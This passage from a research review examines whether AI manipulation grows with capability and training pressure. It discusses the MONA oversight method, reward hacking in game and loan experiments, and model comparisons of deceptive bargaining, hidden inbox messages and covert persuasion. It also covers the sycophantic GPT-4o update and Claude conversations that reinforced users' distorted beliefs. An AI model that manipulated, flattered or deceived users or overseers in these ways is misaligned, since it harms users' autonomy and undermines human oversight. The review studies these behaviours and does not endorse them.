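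That comparison is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often a single step would mislead someone. Shah's example involves an honest mistake that becomes obvious on the next screen. When the assistant in the booking experiment discouraged a customer, the whole manipulation fitted into one message and nothing later exposed it. Turner's objection to Arthur also applies, since Turner expected a smart agent to find misleading descriptions only three paragraphs long. To test the reply, researchers would have to keep the task fixed, vary the length of the steps, and measure how often human judges approved of something misleading.

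Shorter steps might help, but they also limit what the agent can learn to do. Lindner advises using the longest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a research agent, that might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. The agent could still write a misleading paragraph within an hour.

### When approval depends on outcomes

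MONA also requires the overseer to judge whether a step seems useful without observing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct this judgment, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges a step | Main drawback or danger |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent learns only plans the overseer could complete |
| Predicts the step's value if the AI continues | The overseer may misjudge that value |
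| Asks a prediction market or research team | Forecasters may foresee a high score without mentioning that cheating produces it |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulation | The agent can nudge them into completing its plan |
| Lets the AI finish in a simulation | The agent can learn any exploit that works in the simulation |
| Lets the AI finish the real task | Training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

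The main experiments used the second method. Farquhar and colleagues then tried something close to the fourth in the loan environment. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from the summary, and used the score for that decision as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model's decisions were influenced by it. The agent was still optimizing only one step, but the approval for that step now depended on the outcome.

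Approval can also depend on outcomes that the overseer imagines. Filan raised an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo about an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a successful book and approves, without realizing that the finished book would be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that such a strategy could score well under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it. They agreed that the most dangerous overseer would foresee a good result but not see that the agent will reach it by bad means. Lindner struggled to think of realistic stories about a person like this, though he thought a prediction market could fail in this way.

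Heath's follow-up varied the quality of approval in Camera Dropbox. He compared the original "oracle" approval, calculated from the intended behavior, with noisy and deliberately misspecified versions and with approval from small trained classifiers. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended play, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In some runs, Heath calibrated the classifiers, adjusting their outputs to make them more accurate as probabilities.

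None of the runs with learned approval returned to the high rates of cheating seen in ordinary training. The best calibrated version never cheated, but it mostly failed at the task, playing as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and ran most setups only once. His classifiers also learned from examples labeled as cheating, which a real overseer wouldn't have for manipulation that nobody had noticed.

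Heath did not test the methods that rely most on simulated outcomes, leaving them for later research, so his results can't show whether safety declines steadily as approval depends more on outcomes. The loan experiment is more direct evidence, but it compared only two methods.

### What MONA would do to a small residual rate

The overseers in the two studies were language models, classifiers and formulas rather than people. The agents were simple game-playing programs and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller, non-frontier model from 2024. Lindner said in 2025 that his team had hoped for a realistic demonstration but hadn't achieved one, partly because multi-step training of language models was still difficult when the project began. The experiments show that removing later rewards can remove the incentive for a multi-step exploit, but not whether people could reliably judge the individual steps of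 a highly capable agent.

MONA would change little for chatbots. Lindner described ordinary training on human feedback as already close to MONA, because it usually optimizes a single response. MONA could make more of a difference for agents trained on long tasks, where early actions can influence how an overseer judges later ones.

The exponential model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose an agent is honest in 99% of cases, manipulates its overseer within a single step in 0.5%, and does so over several steps in the other 0.5%. If both kinds of manipulation have a net approval advantage of 1 point, ordinary training at $1/b = 5$ raises manipulation to 60% of cases. If MONA changes the advantage of multi-step manipulation to −1, multi-step manipulation almost disappears, but single-step manipulation still grows to 43%. Unlike a patch, MONA removes multi-step manipulation without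 anyone having to detect it. To keep single-step manipulation from growing, developers would still need to use overseers who can recognize a misleading step or reduce the optimization pressure.

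## Manipulation rates measured across models and in deployed assistants

How easily an overseer can recognize a misleading step depends partly on how good the AI is at misleading people. Comparisons between models can test Yudkowsky's prediction that manipulation grows with capability, but only if they separate how well a model can manipulate from how often it tries. If a new model tried half as often as its predecessor but each attempt was three times as likely to succeed, it would mislead 50% more people.

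Models have clearly become very persuasive, but it is much less clear that they manipulate more often. Most tests give the model a hidden goal, and trends in records of ordinary use could reflect changes in the users rather than in the models.

### How persuasive the models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practiced for hours and were offered £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

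The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Persuading people with relevant facts isn't manipulation, so the experiments don't show that the AI misled anyone. The result still matters for oversight, because an overseer who receives twenty claims in one reply has less time to check each one. But the experiments compared AI with people, not newer models with older ones, so they can't establish a trend.

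Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative ability and frequency together, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. Some then discussed the topic with the model, while others read cards that argued mostly for one side. Afterward, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

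The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. They told one version to use manipulative cues. They didn't ask the other version to manipulate anyone, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. They counted cues only in the policy conversations, where the first version used at least one of the eight cues in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%.

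The extra manipulation often made no measurable difference. On public policy, both versions persuaded more people than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In finance, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening preferences people already had, but no better at reversing them or getting people to stake money. It reversed significantly more preferences than the other version only in health. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs, while maligning outsiders was correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

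Fear, guilt and maligning outsiders were the most common cues in both versions, so the study gives no clear sign of a shift toward fear and guilt. Yudkowsky's argument might lead us to expect one, because the instruction not to deceive did not rule out those appeals.

The 8.8% figure comes from a model pursuing a hidden goal, so it is not a residual rate for an ordinary assistant. It is also a share of replies, not conversations. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one.

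The study tested only one model, so it provides a baseline for later comparisons but no trend. Both versions used more manipulative cues in simulated conversations than with real people, so a developer who tested one model with human participants and the next with simulated ones could record an increase caused entirely by the change in test. Recruiting participants from a different country could also change measured success, since results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

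### A low rate in one task says little about another

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios across six tasks. They varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, what the model stood to gain, and how hard it was to succeed without manipulation.

| Task | What the researchers counted | What changed the result most |
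|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating a private valuation by more than 10% | The penalty for overstating it |
| Debate | Moving jurors toward the false side | What the jurors believed beforehand |
| Village | Keeping tokens instead of adding them to a shared pool | How the instructions described the goal |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers to a buyer's questions | How defective the product was |
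| Committee | Rating a favored candidate above comparable rivals | How weak the favored candidate was |
| Inbox | Hiding messages on an unwelcome topic from the user | How the instructions described the goal |

For each of the first five tasks, the researchers ranked the models by their results when the instructions permitted manipulation, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlations for the ten pairs of tasks averaged 0.055, and four were negative. The model that scored highest in the debate was the least manipulative in the sales task.

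With only six models, a single correlation would typically be about 0.45 away from zero even if the rankings were unrelated, so the individual values, which ranged from −0.60 to 0.55, are weak evidence. The average is more informative because chance would typically move it by only about 0.14. If these models had a strong general tendency to manipulate, the average would probably have shown it.

The tasks also measure different things. The debate score reflects how well a model persuades, since the researchers assigned it the false side, while the sales score reflects how often it chooses to mislead. A model can be persuasive and still rarely choose to mislead, so we shouldn't expect these two rankings to agree. In the village game, a model could score high by openly keeping its tokens, which is selfish but not necessarily manipulative.

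A single model could behave very differently from one task to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 was no more likely to hide unwelcome messages than others in nearly every version of the inbox task, even when the instructions allowed it. A developer who tested only the inbox task would have put its residual manipulation rate at about zero, but it overstated its valuation in 11.9% of bargaining cases. Llama 3.3 70B overstated its valuation slightly less often, in 9.5% of cases, but it was about 20 percentage points more likely to hide unwelcome messages than others, even when told never to let the topic influence it.

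The models also differed in how much they exaggerated. True valuations were never above 100, yet 97% of GPT-5.5's overstatements were by more than 200 points, compared with 6% of Claude's and 1% of Llama's. A rate that counts every overstatement equally does not show this difference.

When Zaman and colleagues made the bargaining penalty so large that a model could never gain by lying, five of the six models almost stopped lying, while Llama, the only one that didn't reason at length before answering, hardly changed. Penalties may therefore work better on models that can weigh them, which bears on whether penalties become less effective as models improve. But the same five models lied more than Llama when there was no penalty, as Yudkowsky would expect of agents that calculate what they can gain. The researchers also stated the penalty in advance and applied it to every lie, whereas a real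 detector misses some. Because only one model didn't reason at length, the difference could have another cause.

The study tested only one model from each developer, so it can't show how any developer's models have changed. Differences between the models reflect their training as well as their capability. There is also some doubt about which versions the researchers used, because their appendix lists GPT-5.5 under the identifier for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro under the identifier for DeepSeek V3.2. They didn't measure whether the models recognized the tests, so the rates in ordinary use could be higher.

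### Do stronger models manipulate more?

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios on topics such as shopping, life plans and emotional support. In each one, GPT-4o played a user who talked to the tested model for four turns. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, rating 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

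Four models averaged more than 30 points: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2. They were among the five models with the highest ratings on Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had the second-highest Arena rating but a significantly lower manipulation score than the other four. Yue and colleagues suggest that greater capability may increase the potential for manipulation, but that training can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative.

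Arena ratings are an awkward measure of capability here because they directly measure voters' approval, using the same kind of formula as a reward model's scores. If voters like flattering or overconfident replies, a manipulative model will get a higher rating without being more capable in other ways. The pattern might then support the claim that approval favors manipulation, but not that capability does.

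The test may also favor capable models. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, so a model that is better at following instructions would probably pursue the goal more effectively. The judge read the model's written reasoning as well as its replies. The researchers told it that even one extra sympathetic sentence could count as manipulation if the model had planned it, and that it shouldn't give a zero lightly. After they adjusted for differences in how generously people scored, the judge's totals correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.46). Reply length alone doesn't explain the ranking, since GPT-5.4 wrote the longest replies.

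Older research on simpler agents suggests that any increase in manipulation with capability may not be smooth. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed rewards in four environments and varied their capability, for example by changing network size or training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the agent's behavior changed abruptly at a certain capability level, and the true reward fell sharply.

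If manipulation has a similar threshold, a low rate in today's models wouldn't guarantee a low rate in the next. But these agents controlled things like simulated traffic and weren't trying to please an overseer. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's later experiments with language models, larger policies were no better at exploiting the reward model. Manipulation may have a threshold, but there is no direct evidence of one.

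### Pressure changes the mix of strategies

Two of the 15 strategies never appeared in the 13,000 dialogues: flatly denying facts the user had described, and defending an error after the user had pointed it out. Subtler strategies were common, such as blurring the meaning of a term or blaming a problem on the user's oversensitivity. Yue and colleagues think safety training heavily penalizes the blatant strategies and leaves models with the covert ones.

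Displacement would produce this pattern, but the study doesn't include the same models before their safety training. The blatant strategies may always have been rare in this kind of conversation. For example, a model can defend an error only after someone points it out, and a simulated user may rarely do that in four turns.

The researchers ran 4,000 more dialogues with changed instructions for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4. In one version, they pressed the model to get a particular result, such as steering the user toward one option or making the user more dependent. In the other, they told it to give complete and objective information, respect the user's autonomy, and avoid implicit guidance and emotional intervention. The table shows how DeepSeek's average scores changed on the 10-point scale.

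| Strategy | Pressed to get a result | Told to respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Making the user dependent | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabricating facts | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Claiming false authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Offering false concessions or promises | −0.23 | −0.39 |

Under pressure, DeepSeek relied more on emotional tactics and less on false information. Yue and colleagues interpret this as the model choosing a more covert route to its goal. A simpler explanation is that some of the instructions called for dependence, so the model produced more of it. Nobody had penalized fabrication in this version, so the shift wasn't a response to a patch.

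The instruction to respect autonomy is more like a patch. All five strategies in the table became less common, but four others increased, including blurring terms and hiding a preferred conclusion behind a show of neutrality. The simulated user also became better at resisting influence, so although the shift looks like displacement, these four did not replace the effect of the other five. Some of the increase may not have been manipulation. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model was phrasing things more cautiously, and a judge looking for false neutrality could easily mistake real neutrality for it.

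With GPT-5.4, by contrast, neither set of instructions had much effect on the user's resistance, though the model's mix of strategies changed somewhat. The comparison suggests that some models are much less sensitive to this kind of pressure. However, the user was also simulated. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI exploited one of the user's weaknesses, so its resistance is a poor guide to how people would react.

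### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Tests with hidden goals can't establish how often an ordinary assistant misleads people. Developers can learn more about that from actual use, although they have less control over which conditions vary.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

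OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

The simulated-user experiments showed that training on users' ratings could produce harmful flattery, and this episode suggests that something similar can happen in a commercial product. The flattery increased after a change in the training reward, without a large increase in capability. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. There is also no sign that the flattery replaced another behavior that OpenAI had penalized, so the episode isn't an example of displacement.

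### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, making moral judgments for them, or taking over important personal decisions. Distorting beliefs is the closest of these to manipulation. Someone who asks Claude to write a breakup message and sends it unchanged may be giving up too much control, but Claude hasn't necessarily misled them.

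Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. They consider this a lower bound, because misled users often don't know it, and those who find out may never return to say so. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would amount to 76,000 conversations daily.

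An average over all conversations hides large differences between subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. If a tenth of all conversations moved from software to relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points with no change in the model.

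When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily, and seldom by inventing facts. In some of the worst cases, it treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that someone was following the user. The user typically asked for confirmation, got it, and then developed the belief further.

The study found that fabrication was rare and flattery was common. Under Yudkowsky's argument, we would expect this pattern if developers had penalized false statements more effectively than excessive agreement. We would also expect it if users mostly arrive with their own beliefs and ask Claude to confirm them. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't examine models trained with different penalties.

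The rates also depend on an AI classifier. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each conversation as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly labeling just one conversation in 2,000 as severe would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

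### Why the rate rose in 2025

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually been disempowered increased during the summer but decreased toward the end of the period.

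The increase roughly coincided with the release of two more capable models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, in May. This timing appears to support Yudkowsky's prediction, but the releases probably don't explain the whole increase, because the rate rose over several months instead of jumping when the models appeared. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any single cause.

Part of the increase came from conversations on the riskiest subjects becoming more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. More of the users also seemed vulnerable, perhaps because vulnerable people became more likely to use Claude or to rate its replies, or because users became more willing to talk about their problems.

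The measured rate can rise when a model improves, because users have fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 involve distorted beliefs and 400 are complaints about ordinary mistakes. If the next model eliminates 300 of those complaints, only 700 rated conversations remain. The 50 that involve distorted beliefs then make up 7.1% of the total instead of 5%, even though the model distorts beliefs as often as before.

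Researchers could separate these effects by giving old and new models the same opening messages and comparing their replies. This would hold the users' requests fixed, but it wouldn't capture how a conversation develops as the user responds to the model. Sharma and colleagues' historical data can't provide this comparison because each user saw only one model's reply.

### What users' ratings reward

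Users gave a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment, and to those with signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgment in ways that went against their own values, probably because many of them had come to regret it. Harmful conversations can therefore get better ratings when users don't notice the harm.

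This is some of the best evidence that manipulation can, on net, win more approval from real users than honesty does. However, users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more honest replies. People seeking reassurance may give high ratings whatever they hear.

Developers don't have to train directly on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose the best reply. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change how often the chosen reply was disempowering.

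This was a fairly strong test, because choosing the best of 32 replies produces a KL divergence of up to about 2.5, and a divergence of 2.1 raised manipulation from 1% to 60% in the exponential model. If the preference model had strongly favored disempowering replies, their share should have risen noticeably. Their net approval advantage on these prompts seems to have been close to zero, so optimizing against this preference model probably wouldn't make them much more common, but it wouldn't remove them either.
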